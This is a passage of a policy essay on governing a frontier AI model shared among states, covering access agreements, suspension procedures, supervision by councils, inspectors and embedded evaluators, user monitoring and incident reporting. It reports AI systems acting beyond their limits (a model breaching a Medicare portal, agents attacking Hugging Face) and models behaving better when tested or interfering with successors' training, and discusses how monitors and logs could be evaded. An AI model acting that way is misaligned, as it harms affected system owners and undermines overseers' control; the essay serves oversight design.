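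UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from about 500,000 British volunteers, used to send approved researchers copies of the data. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform for analysis, and in 2024 it began to make the platform, rather than downloads, the normal route to the data. Researchers now run their programs on the platform and take away their results. This gives UK Biobank better oversight and saves universities from storing enormous genome files, but it makes researchers depend on the platform's prices and tools. UK Biobank also cannot recall the copies it sent out earlier. An institution that began by licensing its model weights and later switched to hosted access would likewise be unable to recall the weights it had already shared.

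Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a widely used test for such arrangements, the "Five Safes", in the early 2000s. It divides the decision about access into people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The last column of the table below adapts the test to a shared model.

| Test | Question for a data archive | Equivalent for a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Has the agency trained and vetted the officials who will use it? |
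| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Is the task permitted, such as checking the software of a national power grid? |
| Safe settings | Can anyone take the data without permission? | Can anyone copy the weights or use a stolen login? |
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person in the records? | Does this version of the model have dangerous skills that the task doesn't need? |
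| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal private information? | Could the answers help someone cause serious harm? |

A strong control in one row can make up for a weaker one in another. The labour ministry that compares employment laws could have thousands of lightly vetted users, since the task is harmless and the institution could give them a version of the model with restricted cyber skills. The agency working on a power grid would need the dangerous skills, so the institution would have to be much stricter about people and settings. The comparison with archives is weakest for outputs, because archive staff can check a table before a researcher publishes it, but no staff could read millions of model answers a day. The institution would have to rely on automatic filters, which make mistakes.

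### Suspended accounts at a virus database

GISAID, a database founded in 2008 for sharing influenza genomes, became the main source of covid-19 genomes during the pandemic. Its users must identify themselves, credit the scientists who supplied the data, and make "best efforts" to collaborate with them. Users may not redistribute the data. These conditions gave laboratories some protection against losing credit for their work, which is probably why many shared their data quickly.

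In March 2023 an international group of scientists found genetic sequences in GISAID from samples that Chinese researchers had taken at a market in Wuhan. Some samples that were positive for SARS-CoV-2 also contained raccoon dog genetic material, which mattered to the debate about the pandemic's origin. After the group published its analysis, GISAID temporarily suspended the group members' accounts, saying they had broken the rules on working with the scientists who had supplied the data. The group replied that it had contacted the Chinese researchers and offered to collaborate.

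The term "best efforts" could support either side, because it sets no limit on how long a scientist must wait and no rule for when an offer gets no answer. GISAID both made the accusation and ruled on it, and its users had no clear route to an independent appeal. Other researchers have complained that they lost access with little explanation. During a pandemic, a scientist without access to GISAID had no equivalent source, so even a short suspension could stop important work and discourage others from publishing inconvenient results. GISAID had a legitimate interest in protecting the laboratories that supplied its data, which might have stopped contributing if they felt cheated. But a written deadline for collaboration and a quick independent review would have protected them just as well.

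### Clauses for a model-sharing agreement

Each of these bodies has some rules that an AI institution could adopt, but none has a complete set. The periods and limits in the table are illustrative.

| Clause | Possible rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The institution certifies each member's security and laws against misuse in advance, and reviews them every year | Fuel bank; NIH archives |
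| Permitted uses | Ordinary public services need no approval for each task. Cyber and biological work needs an approved project. Nobody may resell raw access or train a rival model on the answers | Test-ban data contracts; influenza framework |
| Tiers by capability | The treaty defines the tiers, and a technical annex assigns models and functions to them | Meteorological data policy |
| Grounds for suspension | A closed list: prohibited use, serious security failure, refusal of an agreed inspection and long-unpaid contributions | GISAID, as a warning |
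| Notice | The member receives written reasons and time to correct the problem. An emergency suspension expires after seven days unless reviewers extend it | Test-ban treaty |
| Appeal | People who took no part in the suspension decide within 30 days | Arbitration in the influenza contract |
| Continuity | Listed essential services keep basic access during a dispute | Fuel bank |

The certification scheme for chip imports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers a starting point for eligibility rules. Haydn Belfield sorts the duties that governments place on AI companies into four groups: giving notice of frontier training runs, describing their security, reporting large data centres and large foreign computing jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. A member that only sends requests to a hosted service would mainly need secure logins and a law that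 punishes officials who misuse them. A member that receives the model weights would need much better security. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met even the third of five recognised security levels, so a strict standard might exclude every member at first.

A ban on "offensive cyber operations" would repeat GISAID's mistake, since security experts attack their own systems to test them. The rule could instead let a member use the model to probe a system only if the member owns it or the owner has agreed in writing. This wouldn't settle every case, because a program written to test a country's own railway may work equally well against a neighbour's. But investigators could use documents to check who owned the system and whether the owner had agreed.

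The continuity clause needs a limit too, since governments would be tempted to call every service essential. Each member could choose which services to protect, as long as together they use no more than a quarter of its normal capacity. In the earlier three-member example, member C received 18.2 units under the weather centre's formula, so it could protect about 4.5 of them. It would probably choose hospitals, emergency calls and benefit payments, and leave out the labour ministry's research. The clause would also have to cover failures by an outside supplier. If the institution hosted a licensed model, it could keep as a backup an older model that it owned or had downloaded, with enough chips to run it for the protected services.

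### A hypothetical: a member accused of a cyberattack

Suppose member A, which pays 60 per cent of the budget, reports that someone has broken into the software that controls its largest port. It accuses member C, which pays 10 per cent and has half the members' combined population. The institution, which hosts the model, finds that an account at C's cyber-defence agency asked the model about flaws in the same software eleven days earlier. C answers that its staff were testing its own ports, which use the same software, and that it suspects an intruder stole the results. The institution's records are consistent with both A's accusation and C's explanation.

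The agreement could lead to the following steps:

| Day | Cyber functions | C's other services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The institution preserves its records and suspends C's access for up to seven days | Continue |
| 2 | C receives written reasons and the relevant records | Continue |
| 7 | Access returns unless independent reviewers extend the suspension | Continue |
| 30 | Investigators report. If C broke the rules, it receives a list of corrections and a deadline | Continue |
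| 60 | If C has not made the corrections, it loses these functions for up to a year | Continue, unless C refuses all cooperation |
| 90 | The appeal panel gives its decision | The listed essential services continue whatever the result |

An emergency suspension is easier to justify when it is narrow. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true and *H* the further harm that a suspension would prevent if it is. The suspension costs C an amount *L* whether or not it is guilty. On these terms alone, the institution should act if

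*pH* > *L*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *L*/*H*. Suppose the further harm would be $100 million. If losing the cyber functions for a week costs C $10 million, the institution should suspend them when it thinks the accusation has more than a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it could only switch off the whole service, at a cost to C of $80 million, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. Nobody could estimate these figures accurately in the middle of a crisis, but separate tiers would clearly let the institution act on weaker evidence without punishing C's hospitals.

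The investigators would need to distinguish between two possible breaches. If C's agency attacked the port, it broke the rule on permitted uses. If an intruder took the results from C's badly protected computers, C failed a security condition, and its access should be restored once it has repaired its systems. C could also have done nothing wrong, because the attacker might have found the flaw without the model, and a log of C's questions cannot rule this out.

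A's best evidence might come from its intelligence service, which would not want to show it to C. The reviewers could examine it in private and give C a summary, but C would struggle to challenge a source it could not see. A sensible rule would allow the seven-day suspension on secret evidence, but allow a year-long one only on evidence that C could answer. A might then threaten to withhold its 60 per cent of the budget. The agreement should treat that threat like any other member's failure to pay, with the same notice and deadline.

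If C had received the weights through a licensed operator, the institution would have depended on the operator's logs and could not have suspended the cyber functions. That is a good reason to offer the most dangerous cyber functions only through a hosted service, even to members that hold the weights of a less capable model.

C's ports would still contain the flaw during the suspension, and the attacker might attack them next. The institution could find the repairs for C, as it might for a non-member's power grid. This would keep C protected without restoring its ability to search for flaws in anyone else's systems.

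## Who would supervise the institution, its members and its users?

When member A accused member C of attacking its port, both would have accepted a verdict only from investigators they trusted. Choosing those investigators is difficult because they would have to supervise the institution, its members and its users. The institution might release a dangerous model or guard its weights badly. A member state might hide machines, alter a model without permission or protect an official who broke the rules. A user might ask for help with a crime. No single method of supervision is enough to detect all of these. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre can't tell what an official typed into a model.

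### A council that approves its own project

Most designs start with a council of member governments. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European laboratory with a Member Representative Board made up of national political representatives. This board would approve a framework setting out the tests and security a model needs once it passes certain levels of capability. A board of independent experts would help the laboratory's leaders write the framework and would then enforce it with the director of security. A second expert board would draft plans for tightening the laboratory's governance as its models become more capable.

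The Centre wants politicians to set strategy and stay out of daily decisions, as they do at the European Space Agency. It argues that political interference has harmed other public agencies, and that added bureaucracy made DARPA, the American defence research agency, less effective. But under this arrangement the laboratory would largely supervise itself. The director of security would check colleagues, and the expert board would enforce rules it had helped to write. The politicians would have independent advice, but their governments would have paid for the model and would be waiting to use it.

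The division of votes on a council also affects how well it can supervise. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, allocates votes by equity, with 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for the other eight founders together, 10 per cent for countries in good standing and 23 per cent for sale to other states and companies.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so either the United States or any four founders can veto them. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes, four of them could block a major decision with a combined 7.5 per cent of the equity.

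Deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules are major decisions. Because enforcement is among them, the United States could veto any penalty against itself. Starting a training run and appointing a security auditor are not listed as major decisions, so on a plain reading the United States could decide both alone, although it would have to follow a policy on safe development approved by two-thirds of the votes.

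Companies that buy equity get no vote, but MacAskill does not say whether their shares still count towards the total when votes are counted. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining 77 per cent counted, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or about 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The only check on the United States in a major decision would then be that five other founders must agree.

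More generally, if *x* per cent of the equity does not count, the United States has two-thirds of the votes when

52/(100 − *x*) ≥ 2/3

which means that *x* must be at least 22. Companies would have to buy nearly everything open to them. But the institution would sell this equity in stages, and at first nobody would own it. If unsold shares didn't count either, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes from the first day.

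It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The possible readings give quite different results:

| Equity that counts | Total | American share of votes | Further equity needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 per cent | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
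| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The draft treaty in the appendix creates a bigger problem because it leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. The United States could then deploy a model or rewrite the treaty without any partner's support under either of the last two counts. MacAskill evidently didn't intend this, since he says the rules should meaningfully limit American power over the most important decisions. Adding the founders' test to the treaty and stating which shares count could fix the problem.

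### An inspectorate like the IAEA's

An inspectorate would not own the model or need it for its own work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. He expects the agency to first check companies' published policies against independent findings, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually send inspectors into the largest data centres.

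Belfield expects national regulation of training to become stricter in stages. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government of a frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually it might need approval in advance, as for a rocket launch. Regulators could also block the release of a finished model until independent tests were satisfactory. An agency could apply the same checks to a shared institution before training and before release.

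An auditor could monitor chips remotely by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen ones. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so the method could help expose secret training without revealing ministries' requests. For the same reason, it could not detect a user misusing a finished model.

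On-site inspection has usually taken a long time to establish. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, by Belfield's count thirteen years after its founding. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. States founding a new institution could write inspection into the treaty from the start, while each still wants something from the others.

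The agency Belfield proposes would both promote AI and police it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. That gives states a reason to join, but an agency that measures its success partly by how widely states use AI may be reluctant to stop a release. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes separate bodies for the two jobs, which seems safer for an institution that already distributes its own model.

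### What became of the promise to embed evaluators

Inspectors who arrive after training may miss the most important evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives several reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

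In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This would be a large change from June, when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

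The companies then tried to limit what the evaluators could publish, and both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

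Anthropic had already named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report, according to Reuters. On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, and Anthropic gave up any right to veto their findings, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms are easiest to compare through METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI:

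| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and records; no internal Slack messages |
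| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms come from its own announcement, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reproduces the wording on redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs the company's approval to publish.

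Under an extra restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of its chief executive's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

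The criticism of OpenAI's terms is fair, because an evaluator who can speak only to approved staff will struggle to find problems that managers don't know about or would rather hide. But both schemes are too new to judge by their results.

### What an outside assessment can establish

A separate METR project gives better evidence of what an outsider can do with deep access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before the September promise and was not part of it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

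Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. A council that relied on the operator's own assessment might never have heard METR's view. This disagreement is the best evidence so far that the supervising body should be independent of the operator.

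The public can't check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. This is plausible, but Anthropic also benefits from keeping the details secret.

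A shared institution could handle this conflict better than a company, because it could withhold information from the public and still show it to its owners. Its supervising body could give the full evidence to security-cleared representatives of every member and publish a shorter version. This would be harder with a licensed model, since the supplier might refuse to let nine governments read about its training methods.

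Independence also depends on who appoints and pays the supervisor. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The members of a shared institution could avoid this problem by appointing the supervisor themselves and fixing its budget for several years, so that neither the institution's director nor a single contributor could cut off its funding.

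Even a fully independent supervisor could not guarantee that a model was safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. The supervisor should therefore be required to keep monitoring a model after approving its release, and should have the power to withdraw it.

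A council, an inspectorate and embedded evaluators have largely different strengths:

| | Governing council | Inspectorate | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Plans, budgets and reports | Buildings, chips and official declarations | Training records, internal tests and conversations with staff |
| Power | Can approve or stop a release | Can report a breach or withhold certification | Can publish findings |
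| Main weakness | Wants the model it is judging | Sees little of how the model behaves | Depends on the access it receives |

The institution could use all three. Evaluators would test the model during training, inspectors would audit the security of the weights, and both would report to the council. The treaty could let the supervising body delay a release by 30 days to stop the council from quietly ignoring a warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The power to delay a release would give the findings some influence without letting unelected experts block a model permanently.

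### Checking member states

How the supervising body should check a member depends on what the member holds. If the member only sends requests to a hosted model, there is little to inspect, so the body would mainly need to know whether the government vets its users, investigates misuse and secures its logins. Belfield describes a similar proposal by other researchers, in which an international body certifies a country's regulation as a whole instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres.

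A member with a licensed operator needs closer checks. It could declare:

- where each copy of the weights is, and on which machines
- who has administrator access
- every fine-tuned version and its purpose
- any loss, theft or attempted theft

Inspectors would then compare the declaration with what they found. Belfield suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, partly to protect trade secrets. If a fraction *m* of the machines breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is about

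1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the machines are in breach, checking 60 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one machine in a thousand is in breach, the same inspection has about a 6 per cent chance. Random visits can catch a country that breaks the rules on a large scale, but will probably miss a single machine set up to copy the weights. Interviews with staff, which the IAEA also uses, might reveal more.

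The agreement should distinguish a breach by a state from a breach by someone within it. If an official in the labour ministry uses the model to write fraudulent emails, the official has broken the rules. The state breaches its own obligations only if it failed to vet the official, ignored a warning or refused to investigate. Without this distinction, governments would have good reason to conceal misconduct by their officials. A state that files paperwork late should be given a deadline to correct it, while one that hides a copy of the weights or refuses an inspection could be suspended.

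*International Institutions for Advanced AI* calls adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult", but describes better prospects where rivalries are smaller. A partnership of friendly middle powers could therefore probably start with stricter inspection than one that included both the United States and China.

### Checking users without reading their work

The institution needs to tell users apart to stop misuse, but it does not need to know their names. A member could verify each official's identity and issue a login that the institution would see only as, say, "labour ministry, user 4182". The member would keep the list of names and disclose one when investigators had grounds to ask. Each user's number would have to stay the same, because otherwise someone could split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests that nobody could connect.

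A log can record only the time, user number, model version and length of each request, without its full text. That is enough to spot a stolen login that suddenly sends thousands of requests at night. The same data also gives clues about what the government is doing. A rival who saw the finance ministry's use jump on a Sunday evening might infer that a currency crisis was coming.

To detect misuse reliably, a person or an automated system must examine what users ask. Governments will not let a multinational staff read cabinet papers or reports of unrepaired flaws in their power grids, and each would have particular reason to worry about employees from other member states. Even METR's team at Anthropic has no access to customer data. Under similar terms, embedded evaluators could supervise the institution that runs the model but not its users.

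Automated screening is the least intrusive option. A filter would check every request and pass only suspicious ones to human reviewers, and members could use attestation to confirm that the institution was running the agreed software. But the filter could raise many false alarms. In the earlier example, 500,000 officials each send 20 requests a day, or 10 million in total. If 100 of those requests are harmful, and the filter catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days.

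Those reviewers could come from the country that sent the request. The institution would send each flagged text, still encrypted, to a national monitor with the right security clearance. The monitor would read it and report only whether it broke the rules. No foreigner would see the draft employment law, and a monitor who knew the ministry could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

The institution could test the monitors by planting forbidden requests. If a monitor hides a fraction *q* of the violations it sees, the chance that *k* planted requests expose it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Ten requests would expose a monitor that hides one violation in five about 89 per cent of the time. But this formula holds only if the monitor hides violations at random. A government would be much more likely to hide violations by its intelligence agency, where outsiders would find it hardest to plant a test. National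 monitors are therefore suited to catching careless officials and criminals with stolen logins, but not a government that breaks the rules deliberately.

A sealed log would help with the last case. The institution would record every request in full but encrypt the record so that its own staff could not read it. Each entry would include a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing or deleting an earlier entry would create a mismatch. The institution would send the latest fingerprint to all members every day, so that it could not rewrite the whole log without members being able to detect it.

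The key could be divided among the member, the supervising body and an independent judge, so that any two of them together could open a particular entry. This would prevent a member accused of an attack from blocking an investigation by withholding its share, and the supervising body from browsing the log by itself. In the port dispute, the judge and one other keyholder could open one account's requests from a few days and leave the rest of C's records sealed.

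Sealed logs don't prevent harm, because nobody reads them until something has gone wrong. A government would also have to accept that two outsiders could read its secrets over its objection. Many governments would refuse this for cabinet papers and would process those on a model they ran themselves. They could still use all three methods for ordinary requests.

The institution should give members access to the most dangerous cyber functions only if they accept a sealed log. Members unwilling to give up their secrecy could not use those functions. The institution would therefore lose some security agencies as users, and security agencies are the users whose mistakes could do the most damage abroad.

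### The Medicare breach and cross-border reports

In June 2026 an AI system breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases of model misalignment that companies admitted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

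Identity checks and request filters would do little to stop a model from attacking an outside system without being asked to, because they are designed to catch people with bad intentions. The warning signs would be in the model's actions, so the institution would need to log every outside system that its models contacted, including during training and testing, and compare these contacts with what the task required.

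A reporting rule must also deal with two delays, the time the operator takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. A rule that allowed 72 hours after the operator had "confirmed" a breach might have changed nothing in the Australian case, since an operator can spend months confirming one. The deadline should run from the first credible sign of a breach. The first report could then be short and incomplete, covering which system the model reached, when, and what it appeared to do.

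That report should go directly to the owner of the affected system and to the national authority responsible for it. Suppose a licensed operator in one member state ran the model that breached the portal. If the operator could report only to its own government, that government might withhold the report to avoid embarrassment. A rule that protected only members would also fail Australia if it had not joined, although its patients' records would be just as exposed.

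Other members would need to know that the model had misbehaved, since the same thing could happen to them. But immediately sending everyone a full report would reveal an unrepaired flaw in Australia's health system. The institution could tell Australia everything immediately, warn other members about the model's behaviour, and share the technical details after Australia had repaired the portal.

Investigators would also need the institution to keep its records long enough. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. If the institution had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone at least a month before Australia learned of the breach. Records of outside contacts are much smaller than full conversations and reveal less about users, so the institution could reasonably keep them for a year.

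The institution would probably have to handle incident reports more than occasionally. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. No court has ruled on that claim yet, but the institution would need staff on duty at all hours and a clear threshold for immediate reporting. It could report every unauthorised entry into an outside system at once and give members regular summaries of lesser incidents.

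Operators would still be tempted to stay silent. Suppose that admitting an incident costs an operator *f* in penalties and lost reputation, that being caught hiding it costs *F*, and that outsiders would discover it anyway with probability *p*. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

*f* < *pF*

If outsiders would discover one incident in four, an operator caught hiding one must lose more than four times what it would lose by admitting it, or it will have no incentive to report. The treaty could raise the penalty for concealment and reduce it for prompt reports. It could also give the supervising body its own access to the records of outside contacts, so that an operator could not count on being the only one who knew about an incident.

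## Would the necessary states agree, and on what legal basis?

Rules on inspection and incident reporting bind only the states that accept them. A shared institution would need founders willing to pay for it, and the United States would have to sell it chips or at least not block the sale. Governments signed several agreements on AI in 2026, but none of their published commitments obliges a state to share a frontier model.

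### What the main parties say they want

The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead in AI, with allies as their customers and suppliers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters in December 2025 that he wanted an edge "so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). He also wanted America to be "the arsenal of AI". In that role, the US could supply its allies but would decide what to send. A frontier laboratory owned by other states would be a competitor in Helberg's sense, even if those states were allies.

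In June 2026 Helberg told an audience that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). At the time, the Commerce Department was barring all foreigners from Fable 5.

China's leaders say the whole world should benefit from AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Business Standard that "AI should not be owned by major countries". In July Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). China has also given grants or loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. None of this gives another government a say over what Chinese companies build next. Kyle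 Chan of Brookings says China and the United States differ in tone because Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. China might become less generous if its models took the lead.

Middle powers mostly want to keep their choices open. Mari Pangestu, an economic adviser to Indonesia's government, said of the American and Chinese camps that "we should be able to be part of both". Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain built a platform on an open Chinese model, and the kingdom has a deal for Nvidia's chips. A shared institution would give such countries a third option, but they might still hesitate to pay for it if joining meant losing either of the other two.

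The leading companies have asked for common safety standards and predictable regulation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also called for slower progress at the frontier. The companies have offered outside evaluators some access to their models, but have not offered governments ownership or a right to the weights. A company that expects to sell its model to each government separately has little reason to let them share a copy.

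### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on AI supply chains, such as minerals, chips, energy and ports. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the European Union. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that Washington chose members for what they could contribute, such as Japan's chip industry or Australia's minerals.

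On 15 November the United States and nine other participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", including software whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage. A frontier model's weights seem to fit that description. The signatories also plan working groups, including one on AI adoption in key sectors. They recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but they don't promise anyone access to a particular model.

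The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) has a firmer legal form. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, and it aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims are broad enough to include a shared model one day, but neither Xinhua nor the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions any duty to provide one.

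The formal rules have not stopped Kazakhstan from joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and was in Shanghai three weeks later for the WAICO ceremony. The country has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia and received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025.

The United States wants to stop countries from joining both its Pax Silica initiative and the Chinese framework. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* on a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not join both. The State Department has since told reporters that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives, but it has not defined that phrase. Pax Silica is a nonbinding declaration with no expulsion procedure, but the United States can instead delay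 chip sales to a country it no longer trusts. Singapore, a founding signatory, says it is considering WAICO, and its decision will show how seriously governments take the warning.

This kind of rivalry would make a worldwide institution very hard to found. It would also complicate a smaller one, because a middle power that hosted Chinese experts or models might lose its standing with its chip supplier.

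### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement is not binding and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at launch.

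The two organisers of an appeal to keep AI under human control, which 22 states support, had different venues in mind. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, preferred a body like the IAEA within the United Nations, but wanted to keep other options open in case a UN label put people off. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

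More than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency by the end of October, according to a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The figure probably includes signatures added later to the September statement, which remained open. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests. That could give these countries influence over American companies even if they had no model of their own, provided they stayed united when a company threatened to leave.

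Canada has come closest to proposing a shared institution. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in a London speech for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). He invited other countries to cooperate but did not offer a model or a budget.

Three more texts followed in November:

| Agreement | Participants | Main commitments | Nearest it comes to sharing a model |
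|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states, ten companies and four civil-society signatories | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | A public store of testing methods and results |
| UK–Norway statement, 12 November | Two states | To explore cooperation on computing, defence and AI security | Secure commercial hosting of public-sector computing |
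| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | The United States and nine other states | Protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure | A working group on adoption |

France signed the Paris Call along with five other governments, all of which had backed the September statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits the two governments only to "explore" working together, so even their hosting plans are tentative.

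Governments have agreed much more about controlling models than about sharing them. This is understandable, since a promise to test models costs a middle power little, while a shared model would cost billions. The evaluation framework could still make sharing easier later, because states that already trust the same tests would find it easier to supervise a model they owned together.

### Why Washington might join, and why it has not

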